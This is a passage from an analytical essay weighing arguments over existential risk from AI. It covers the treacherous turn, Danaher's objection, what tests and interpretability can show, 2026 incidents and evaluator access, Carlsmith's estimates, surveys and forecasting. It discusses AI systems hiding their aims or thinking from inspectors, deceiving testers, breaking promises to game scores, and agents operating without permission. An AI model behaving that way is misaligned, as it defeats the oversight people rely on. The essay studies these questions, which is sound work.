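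Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such warnings are not enough, because the first attempt at a system able to defeat humanity has to succeed. Every's *AI Doomsday For People Who Don't Wear Fedoras* explains their reasoning that trial and error works only when people can survive an error, and that a single error here could end humanity. Nobody would be left to study the failure, whereas LeCun's engineers could study the wreckage of a jet and build a better one.

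They are right that nobody could learn from that last failure, but earlier lessons could still be useful. The Los Alamos physicists also had no room for error, but they could rely on calculation, whereas AI developers have to rely on experience with weaker systems. What they learn from those systems has to hold for stronger ones.

### When lessons from weaker systems would not carry over

Experience with weaker systems could mislead developers in several situations.

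- The weaker systems behave well only because they have no chance of winning. Ordinary tests then can't show what a system would do with a real chance.
- The system can tell a test from real use, so its behaviour in tests is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.
- Important abilities arrive suddenly. According to Bensinger and colleagues, Go programs went in about a year from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one to the best. Anyone testing them once a year would have missed everything in between.
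- Developers repair a symptom and leave its cause. Training Claude on copies of a test, for instance, improved its score on that test but not on broader audits.
- New systems replace old ones faster than people can study their failures, which is likelier if AI does much of the research.
- One developer learns the lesson, but a competitor ignores it.

Several of these problems shrink if developers test more often, take more time or accept common rules. Language models have also improved less abruptly than the Go programs did. The first problem is harder to solve, because testers can't safely give a system a real opportunity to take over. They can stage a fake one, but a sufficiently capable system might recognize that it's fake.

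### Danaher's objection

The philosopher and legal scholar John Danaher (2015), in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, argues that the treacherous turn proves too much. He compares it to a reply that sceptical theists make in the debate about God and evil. The philosopher William Rowe argued that an all-powerful and perfectly good God would not allow suffering that served no greater good. He imagined a deer dying unseen in a forest fire. Its suffering seems pointless, so it probably is, which counts against the existence of such a God. Sceptical theists answer that God may have reasons people can't understand, so the fact that suffering looks pointless is no evidence that it is.

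Critics propose testing an AI many times in a closed environment and releasing it only if it seems benevolent. Bostrom rejects a similar inference here, arguing that an unfriendly AI would also seem benevolent. In both debates, believers explain away the evidence by appealing to a mind much greater than ours, whose plans we may not be able to understand.

If sceptical theism is right, someone who finds an injured child tied to a tree can't be sure that the suffering serves no greater good, and so seems to have no clear reason to help. Danaher sees a comparable problem for Bostrom, who suggests that an AI might also hide how capable it is. A machine that looks harmless or stupid might then be dangerous. Danaher asks whether Google's self-driving car or Watson, IBM's quiz-playing program, might already be biding its time.

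Danaher considers two responses. One is to treat this as a reductio ad absurdum, in which an idea is refuted by the absurd conclusion it leads to. David Hume pointed out that past sunrises can't prove that the sun will rise tomorrow, but nobody lives by that doubt. Perhaps people should likewise go on trusting careful tests of AI. The other response is to accept the conclusion, in which case people should be even more worried than Bostrom is and should shut down all AI research. Danaher thinks the comparison with God gives some support to the second response. Believers hold that God made everything, so everything they see is some evidence of God's intentions, whereas tests in a closed environment reveal only a little about an AI. He doesn't dismiss AI risk, but wants the debate to set a higher standard for which merely possible scenarios deserve attention.

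The Watson example weakens the reductio. A treacherous turn requires a lasting goal, an understanding of the developers' intentions and the ability to plan around them, and there was no reason to think that a quiz program had any of these. Someone can take the scenario seriously for a system that has all three without suspecting every computer. But Danaher's question of whether any evidence could show that such a system was safe remains open.

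### What tests and inspection can show

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong good behaviour is as evidence of safety. Suppose a new system has an 80% chance of being safe, a 15% chance of being misaligned and careless, and a 5% chance of being misaligned but careful. The careless kind fails one test in ten, and the other two kinds never fail. The system passes 50 independent tests. Developers then inspect its internals with a tool that detects 80% of misaligned systems of either kind and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. The tool does not flag the system.

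| Possibility | Before testing | After 50 passed tests | After a clean inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 80% | 94.0% | 98.7% |
| Misaligned and careless | 15% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Misaligned and never slips | 5% | 5.9% | 1.3% |

The tests provide evidence of safety because they almost eliminate the careless kind of system. Danaher's problem affects only the last row, the system that never slips. Good behaviour is not evidence against having such a system, and the chance of having one even rises slightly as the tests rule out the careless kind. More tests of the same sort would not help, but the inspection does, because it depends on something other than behaviour.

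Bostrom anticipated this reply. In a passage Danaher quotes, he says that a clever enough AI would realize that its developers might be watching its internal workings and "adjust its thinking accordingly". If it could do this perfectly, the tool would flag misaligned systems no more often than safe ones, so passing an inspection would be no evidence that a system is safe. But if a defender says the same about every possible check, the hypothesis becomes unfalsifiable and Danaher's objection succeeds.

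But perfect concealment is a strong claim, because the system would have to manage it from the start. Bostrom allows for a brief moment after an AI first thinks of deceiving people and before it hides that thought. Developers can also compare versions of a model saved during training, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, and find tendencies that good scores would have hidden. If the ability to deceive develops gradually, weaker models should also try to deceive people and get caught, so the treacherous turn hypothesis makes a testable prediction. The o3 versions that broke promises partly fit this prediction, though they broke them to get a good score rather than power.

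Nobody knows the real figures for the table. Researchers can't measure how often a tool would catch a dangerous deceiver until they have confirmed examples to test it on, and interpretability illusions make a clean result harder to trust. Fifty similar tests may also provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones. Inspection can restore evidence in principle, but nobody has a good estimate yet of how much.

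### Correction in 2026

The events of 2026 partly test Pinker's expectation that warning signs prompt action. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, the company did not disclose this until the end of July, and outsiders learned only in August how much worse it was than the first announcements had implied. These dates suggest that information about the most serious incidents took two to three months to come out, a delay that would matter a great deal if AI were improving quickly.

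Companies then gave outsiders more access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees, and compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These arrangements make it harder for a company to keep a problem to itself, but the company still controls access and some of what the public sees, and the evaluators have no power to stop a training run.

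METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside the leading companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start operating without permission on a small scale, but could not have kept a large operation going if the company was determined to stop it. The report also concludes that this margin of safety would probably shrink in the coming months.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

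In this case a developer stopped at a checkpoint before any disaster forced it to, which none of the leading labs did in 2023. However, the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about a twentieth of the six weeks. The estimate comes from a model built by forecasters who take the risk very seriously, but a small effect is plausible, since Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and the delay doesn't bind its competitors.

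Extra time also helps only if developers know how to use it. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) quotes a September post in which Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". In December, the company's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside its models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had found in May that some training does carry over to very different situations. But AI developers can't yet count on a correction that works in one situation to hold in the next, the way engineers can expect a redesigned turbojet part to work on every flight.

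## Probability estimates, expert opinion and the motives behind the fear

Critics have cast doubt on each of the five steps but have not ruled any out. How much to worry therefore depends on how likely all five steps are together, and on which side has to supply the evidence.

### The burden of proof

In *AI Dangers*, the computer scientist Devdatt Dubhashi and the linguist Shalom Lappin (2017) complain that much, perhaps all, of the argument rests on "mere logical possibility". A superintelligence that destroys humanity is logically possible, but so are countless other disasters that nobody prepares for. Before responding to a threat, they want a good estimate of the risk and an understanding of the technology or natural process behind it. They think scientists have both for climate change and gene editing, but not for AI.

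Their own verdict fails this test. They call the probability of the Singularity "exceedingly small" for the foreseeable future, but also say that a meaningful estimate is hard to compute and that AI is too immature for credible risk assessment. Nobody can be confident that a risk is tiny if it can't be estimated. Their technical reasons are also out of date. They pointed out that most advances in deep learning needed labelled examples and concerned narrow tasks such as image recognition, but today's language models learn mainly from unlabelled text and can do a wide range of tasks.

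Thorstad's demand for strong evidence of explosive growth is harder to answer. But it is a standard for believing that such growth will happen, and people often have good reason to guard against things they don't believe will happen. Families insure their houses even though a fire in any given year is very unlikely. If the chance of human extinction were 1%, and some measure cut it to 0.9%, that measure would save about 8 million of the world's 8 billion people on average.

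On its own, this reasoning would justify a precaution against any imaginable disaster, provided the disaster were bad enough. Defenders still have to show that the probability isn't negligible and that the precaution would reduce it. They need more evidence for precautions that require greater sacrifices. Making companies report dangerous incidents is a small burden, so modest evidence is enough. A permanent worldwide ban on machines smarter than people would need much stronger support, because it would give up whatever medicines and wealth those machines might have produced.

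### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's 2021 report contains the best-known attempt to calculate the probability. He divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that make plans, understand their own situation and outperform the best humans at important tasks | 65% |
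| There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

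The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Changing just two of the factors can change the result greatly. Someone impressed by the progress of 2026 might raise the first premise to 95% and, after reading about models that side with their graders, the third to 60%, which makes the product 11%. Someone more impressed by Anthropic's success in teaching Claude ethical reasons, and by the obstacles that RAND found, might keep Carlsmith's first figure but lower the third to 20% and the fifth to 10%, which makes it 0.6%. Carlsmith's reviewers differed far more. Thorstad's estimate was 0.00002%, Tarsney's 3.5% and Soares's above 77%.

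Judging each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true can make a large difference. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI systems are good at hiding their aims. If they are, there is a 90% chance that they seek power and, separately, a 90% chance that people fail to stop them. If they aren't, both chances are 10%. Each of these two events then has an overall probability of 50%, and multiplying them as if they were unrelated gives 25%. The correct answer is 41%, because both events are more likely if the systems are good at hiding their aims. Ignoring such links can also make an estimate too high. A trillion dollars of damage would alarm governments, so people might be more likely to prevent the outcome in the fifth premise once the fourth had come true.

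Long chains of premises can bias the result even when someone gets these conditions right in principle. People are reluctant to give any premise a probability close to 100%, and six premises at 80% each multiply to only 26%. If the same argument is split into ten premises at 80%, the total falls to 11%, although nothing about the world has changed. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy, and Soares thinks Carlsmith's report commits it. A pessimist could bias the estimate in the other direction by listing ten things that must all go right for humanity to survive.

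A single chain also covers only one route to disaster. Carlsmith's figure leaves out people who deliberately use AI to destroy others, and anything that happens after 2070. Three independent routes, each with a 5% chance, would give about a 14% chance of at least one catastrophe. Real routes share some steps, such as the feasibility of very capable AI, so they would tend to occur or fail together, and the total would be somewhat lower.

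### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 AI researchers in 2024 and published the results in 2026. According to Alexander, the respondents had presented papers at large AI conferences, and most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. He also reports that 72% wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority.

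In October 2023, AI Impacts ran a larger survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Among the 1,321 who answered a question about extinction or similar disempowerment with no time limit, the median estimate was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, because a minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up. These answers are hard to reconcile with Dubhashi and Lappin's claim that most leading AI researchers considered the danger exceedingly small.

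The estimates depended on how the question was worded. One group of respondents gave the probability that AI would cause such an outcome, and their median was 5%. Another group gave the probability that it would happen because people were unable to control AI, and their median was 10%, even though the second event is a special case of the first and so can't be more likely. Nobody contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two questions, but the gap suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate.

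Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. On the extreme assumption that everyone else would have answered below 10%, the share of researchers answering 10% or more would fall from between 38% and 51% to between 6% and 8%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes its efforts to reduce this kind of bias, and notes that a survey about 50% larger had a response rate of 4%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* presents other criticisms of the 2023 survey, including objections to its funding and its links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good possible with limited resources and treats AI as a leading threat to humanity.

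Who answers a survey can matter even more than how many people answer it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey in which people attending an event on the subject at Harvard University answered almost the same question. Their mean estimate before the event was 50.5%, about three times the researchers'. People who choose to attend such an event are plainly not a random sample, and the same may be true, to a lesser degree, of researchers who answer a long questionnaire about the future of AI.

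Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Policy surveys like this one don't measure how likely respondents think extinction is, since someone could favour a slowdown or a stop because of job losses or cyberattacks and still think extinction very unlikely.

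Expert opinion doesn't settle the matter either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects individual estimates that run from less than 0.01% for LeCun, through 20% for the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that nobody can control superintelligence. The figures are second-hand and use different definitions of doom, but differences in definition don't explain a gap that wide. LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Geoffrey Hinton. Swoboda and colleagues observe of Hinton and LeCun that disagreement on this scale means at least one group of leading experts is badly wrong.

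The surveys show that the worry is common among people who build and study AI, so it is not a fringe view. They are much weaker evidence that 5% or 10% is the right probability. Knowing how to train a neural network helps someone judge whether superintelligence is feasible, but it gives no special insight into how governments would react to a dangerous one.

### Superforecasters and AI experts

Superforecasters are people with exceptional records of predicting political and economic events. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 of them and 80 experts on various threats to humanity estimated the risks of this century. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and 2.1%. Months of discussion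 barely narrowed the gap between the two groups.

Sceptics can reasonably say that the superforecasters have shown they can predict things, whereas the experts may have entered the field because they were already afraid. But superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions. They also underestimated AI progress, giving a 2.3% chance in the same tournament to the mathematics result that AI achieved in 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated recent progress the most.

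By spring 2026, superforecasters were no longer the slowest to expect AI progress, at least on one measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a panel's forecasts of when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. This doesn't show that superforecasters have become more afraid, since someone can expect very capable software soon and still think that people will keep control of it. That belief may always have been the reason for their low extinction estimates.

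### Whether the numbers mean anything

Pinker regards these probabilities as little more than moods expressed as numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor argued similarly in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of earlier crashes, and astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of motion. People estimating AI risk have no earlier case of a species building a superintelligence and no comparable theory. They have to rely on personal judgment, and nobody can check its accuracy for events this rare.

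Small probability estimates are hard to check. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated dangers, when the true chance of each is 0.1%. Most likely none of them happens, but there would be about a 5% chance of that even if the forecaster were right. It therefore takes hundreds of resolved forecasts to tell 1% from 0.1% with any confidence. For human extinction there can't be even one, because nobody would be alive to score it.

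This is a good reason to distrust any single figure, including Carlsmith's. It applies equally to the sceptics' estimates, since "preposterous" and "exceedingly small" are also claims about probability, even without a number. A government can't avoid the problem by refusing to estimate, because if it does nothing, it is acting as though the risk were too small to matter.

Explicit numbers also help people find where they disagree. If two readers fill in Carlsmith's table and one gets 0.6% while the other gets 11%, they can see which premises they disagree on and look for evidence about those. Policymakers can then work with ranges rather than a point estimate. If a measure makes sense at both 0.6% and 11%, they don't need a more precise figure to adopt it, but a survey median of 11% isn't enough reason to adopt a drastic measure that makes sense only at 11%.

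### Religion and science fiction

Some critics try to explain the fear instead of estimating the danger. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and scholar Dejan Grba (2025) traces speculation about AI to science fiction, religious longing and the interests of the technology industry. Science fiction has inspired generations of engineers, and some universities use it to teach AI, but Grba warns that it can make certain ideas seem natural whether or not they are sound. The Singularity, which some mock as "the rapture of the geeks", also resembles religious prophecy, with an approaching moment after which people are either saved or destroyed.

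The fear of superintelligence does resemble apocalyptic stories, which is a reason for caution because people have often found such stories convincing without good evidence. But many true warnings resemble them too. A physicist who described nuclear war in 1950 was predicting fire from the sky and the end of civilization. Science fiction can also bias people against an idea if they dismiss anything that reminds them of a film. Stories may also have affected AI systems, as Kutasov and colleagues suspect in Claude's case.

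Grba is less reliable on the arguments themselves than on culture. His account of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* shows how easily explaining why people believe something can replace finding out what they believe. He presents the book as an example of the belief that any intelligent being will try to dominate, because natural selection made people and animals that way. Bostrom's argument relies on instrumental convergence and needs no such premise. Grba also says that Bostrom doesn't explain how superintelligence would emerge, although the book describes several routes in detail.

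### Warnings as marketing

Another explanation is that AI companies spread the fear because they profit from it. Alexander distinguishes three versions of this charge. Companies may be advertising, since customers could infer that a product capable of killing everyone can also handle routine office work. They may want to distract the public from plagiarism and water use. Or they may hope that frightened governments will let only a few large companies build AI.

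Alexander replies that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, as the survey of mostly academic researchers suggests. Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later wrote "AI 2027" with Alexander and others, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander also points out that Amodei was discussing the risk with Yudkowsky in 2013, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed.

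The warnings grew louder in 2026. That July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. "This is not a marketing stunt," he added, in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). According to Coxon, executives tone down their fears in public, whereas the marketing theory predicts that they would exaggerate them.

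This evidence makes it very hard to believe that companies invented the fear, but they may still exploit it. A sincere belief can be good for business, and people who expected AI to become enormously powerful were more likely both to fear it and to found companies to build it. An agreement to slow down could also protect today's leading companies from newcomers, depending on how governments wrote the rules.

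Sceptics have interests too. LeCun, who says he isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Tyler Johnston (2026) examined more than 10,000 Twitter posts from dozens of accounts that attacked people who warn about AI. The attacks rose sharply after Coxon's resignation. Much of the activity came from accounts tied to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and political groups close to the industry such as Leading the Future. But Johnston used keyword searches to find accounts promoting these attacks, so his sample can't show how typical they are of sceptics. Some of the accounts had no known ties to the industry, and he acknowledges that wealthy donors also fund the side that warns about AI.

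### Distraction from present harms

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, argues that talk of machines taking over draws attention away from what AI companies already do, such as surveillance. Shoshana Zuboff, who popularized the term "surveillance capitalism" for businesses that profit from personal data, likewise sees the danger in the companies, not in a future machine. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in AI, suspects that people who invest heavily in the technology they warn about are deliberately diverting attention. Even Thorstad, whose main objections are philosophical, has written that focusing on existential risk could come at the expense of people whom AI is harming now.

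Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that discussing existential risk has the four effects attributed to it: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy debates, companies steering attention towards the future, and politicians legislating for the future instead of the present. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply. Politicians have also kept addressing present harms. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several laws against deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Frightening legislators would also be a risky way for a company to avoid regulation.

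They conclude that the argument is "largely unsupported" but allow that some trade-offs exist. A researcher who spends a year on superintelligence can't spend that year cleaning biased data. Their examples date from 2024 or earlier, before the alarm of autumn 2026, when a distraction effect would have been easier to detect.

A related argument is that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or malicious, so correcting those ordinary failings would also address the risk of extinction. Swoboda and colleagues agree that this would prevent many harms. But if every disaster counts as a human failing, advice to reduce human failings provides no specific guidance. To know which failings to correct, developers would still have to study how a superintelligence might escape control.

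Even if concern about existential risk were proven to be a distraction, that would show only that people should talk about it less or divide their money differently. It would not show whether the danger is real. A hospital, for example, can spend too much on a rare disease that does exist.

### What a motive can show

Motives matter when someone asks others to take their word for something. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that AI is existentially dangerous, and an executive warns that it is. If the executive would be 90% likely to give this warning if the danger were real and 80% likely if it weren't, the reader's estimate should rise only to about 5.6%. A warning that costs the speaker money is better evidence of sincerity, so Coxon's resignation should count for more than a chief executive's speech. But it can't show that he is right, because people also make sacrifices for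 false beliefs.

An argument doesn't depend on trust in the person who makes it. Rejecting one because of its source is the genetic fallacy, whether the objection is to a worried researcher's links to effective altruism or a sceptic's shares in an AI company. Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in 2023. That is a reason to check their examples carefully, but it is true that Newsom signed the deepfake laws, regardless of who cites it. Carlsmith wrote his report at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research. Readers who suspect that this influenced his six probabilities can substitute their own and multiply again.

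## Observations that would settle the question

Anyone who assigns probabilities to Carlsmith's six premises will want to revise those probabilities as events unfold. An observation is decisive only if it is much more likely on one side's view than on the other's. Most news about AI helps little because both sides expected it. For example, a new model that programs better than the last one would surprise neither Pinker nor Alexander.

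### How far evidence should move an estimate

Bayes' rule expresses this idea as arithmetic. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the five-step argument is right, so the odds are 1 to 9. They then see evidence that is four times as likely if the argument is right as if it is wrong. Multiplying the odds by four makes them 4 to 9, a probability of 4/13, or about 31%. Further independent evidence of the same strength would raise the estimate to 64%.

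The absence of evidence counts too. Suppose the chance of seeing that evidence within two years is 40% if the argument is right and 10% if it is wrong. If two years pass without it, a 10% estimate that the argument is right should fall to about 7%. Anyone who would be more worried if a result appeared has to be less worried if it doesn't, because an observation can't test the argument if either outcome would count as support.

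People's conclusions also depend on their initial estimates. Evidence that raises one person's estimate from 10% to 31% raises another's from 0.1% to only 0.4%, so two people can respond correctly to the same facts and remain far apart.

### A test for each step

These tests apply that standard to the five steps. The dates are rough guesses made in December 2026.

| Step | Would support the critic | Would count against the critic | How soon |
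|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | New models stop improving at long, open-ended work, such as running a research programme, while still well below the best people | One system matches leading experts at such work and at unfamiliar physical jobs | 2027 to the early 2030s |
| Speed | With computing power held fixed, AI research speeds up for a while and then slows | With computing power held fixed, the speed-ups keep growing | One to three years |
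| Power | Defenders with comparable AI quickly remove escaped agents, and machines still need people to run mines and chip factories | Agents survive for months on computers they have broken into while skilled teams hunt them, or machines run a whole chip supply chain | A year or two for exercises, perhaps decades for factories |
| Goals | Good behaviour in weaker models correctly predicts behaviour in stronger ones, in situations new to both | Stronger models trained the same way pursue lasting goals that nobody gave them | With each new generation of models |
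| Correction | Auditors reliably find goals that another team has hidden in a model, and companies stop when they find a real one | Auditors miss more hidden goals as models improve, or companies carry on after a clear warning | Now for hidden goals, at the next serious warning for companies |

The question of feasibility would take longest to settle in the critic's favour. Newport wrote in September 2026 that superintelligence is many key innovations away and that "simply scaling" language models won't be nearly enough. A single sufficiently capable system would prove him wrong, but confirming his view would take more than one year without progress, because progress might resume.

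To test how quickly AI systems can improve AI training, a company could set aside a fixed number of chips, let successive systems use them to find better training methods, and time each doubling of training efficiency. Shrinking intervals, such as nine, seven and five months, would suggest that the process was self-sustaining, while growing ones, such as nine, eleven and fourteen months, would suggest that it was slowing down.

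The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep improving itself through many orders of magnitude with a fixed pool of chips and roughly fixed data. Moving from 20% to 50% requires evidence that is four times as likely on one view as on the other, and a clean experiment with fixed chips might well provide it.

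Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagree about how much the generally good behaviour of today's AI systems reveals about later ones. Before training a new model, developers could use its predecessor's behaviour to predict how often it will lie or resist shutdown in unfamiliar situations, and record the forecast. Accurate forecasts over several generations would support LeCun's comparison with jet engines. But as Danaher's argument implies, the record would look the same if a model were behaving well only until it had a chance to act against its developers.

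Researchers can partly test their ability to detect hidden goals by planting one in a model. One team trains the model to conceal a goal, and a second team tries to find it without being told what it is. Because the first team knows the goal, it can measure how often the second team succeeds. However, a planted goal may be easier to find than one that arose unintentionally during training.

### Two studies of the disagreement

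*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt by the Forecasting Research Institute to find tests that both sides would accept. The institute used adversarial collaboration, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance what evidence would change their minds. The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly safety researchers. Over eight weeks in 2023 they read, argued online and talked in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

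Neither group changed its views much. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median in the concerned group fell from 25% to 20%, and three of the six people who lowered their forecasts credited policymakers' response to AI. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the remaining gap. To get from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times more likely if the risk is real than if it isn't, or roughly four independent pieces of evidence as strong as the one in the earlier example.

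The researchers and participants proposed about 250 cruxes, which are questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics would be more worried if this happened, and the concerned group would be reassured if it didn't. Yet Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points. In 2026 METR found that agents could plausibly start operating without permission on a small scale, which is part of what a yes would require.

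The two groups also looked for different evidence. The concerned group's best cruxes were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power. Progress in many AI capabilities was a weak crux for both. Both groups already expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They differed much more about what would follow. The concerned group's median estimate of when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

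Twenty-two hand-picked people can't represent everyone on either side. The study counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people or a tiny world economy. Billions of people living permanently under machine rule would not have counted, so the sceptics' 0.12% doesn't cover every kind of existential catastrophe. The groups' medians were much closer, at 30% and 40%, when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters that included very low well-being.

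In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied the dispute without bringing anyone together. They had language models extract arguments about AI from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which interviews many scientists and technology executives. This produced 1,943 conclusions, 209 of them about existential risk. The models sorted the premises behind each conclusion into facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values, then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones to find claims that could not both be true.

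| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements about existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 29% | 40% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% |
| Present facts | 39% | 19% |
| Values | 17% | 11% |

For example, LeCun and Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable but make different predictions. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and good systems to contain bad ones, while Yampolskiy thinks there is no second chance after an existential mistake. The method can also detect disputes about values, which accounted for about a third of the disagreements over AI companions.

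Podcast guests often leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer many of them. Two human reviewers checked 200 extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but this check covered only the extraction, not the later comparisons. Still, the result agrees with the Institute's study, which used a completely different method. This is encouraging for anyone looking for tests, because experiments can check causal claims, and forecasts can be checked once their dates arrive. But on the Institute's evidence, most of the relevant forecasts concern the years after 2030, so they cannot be checked until then.

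### How past forecasts have fared

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened, including his own. FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro are tests of difficult mathematics and competitive programming.

| Event or measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
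| Length of software task that AI completes with 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems | AI researchers' median: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters did, but still greatly underestimated it on both tests. AI company leaders were the main group to overestimate progress, and only slightly. Todd suggests that what they predicted would happen within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic output or employment, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that adoption is slow.

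In August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) listed five settled forecasts, four of which were wrong, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five cases are too few to show much, and the site collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, so it is bound to include many that were too bold. Sceptics have made conspicuous errors too. Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* reviews the record of Zitron, a widely cited critic of the industry. He called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024, and its revenue rose 22% the following year.

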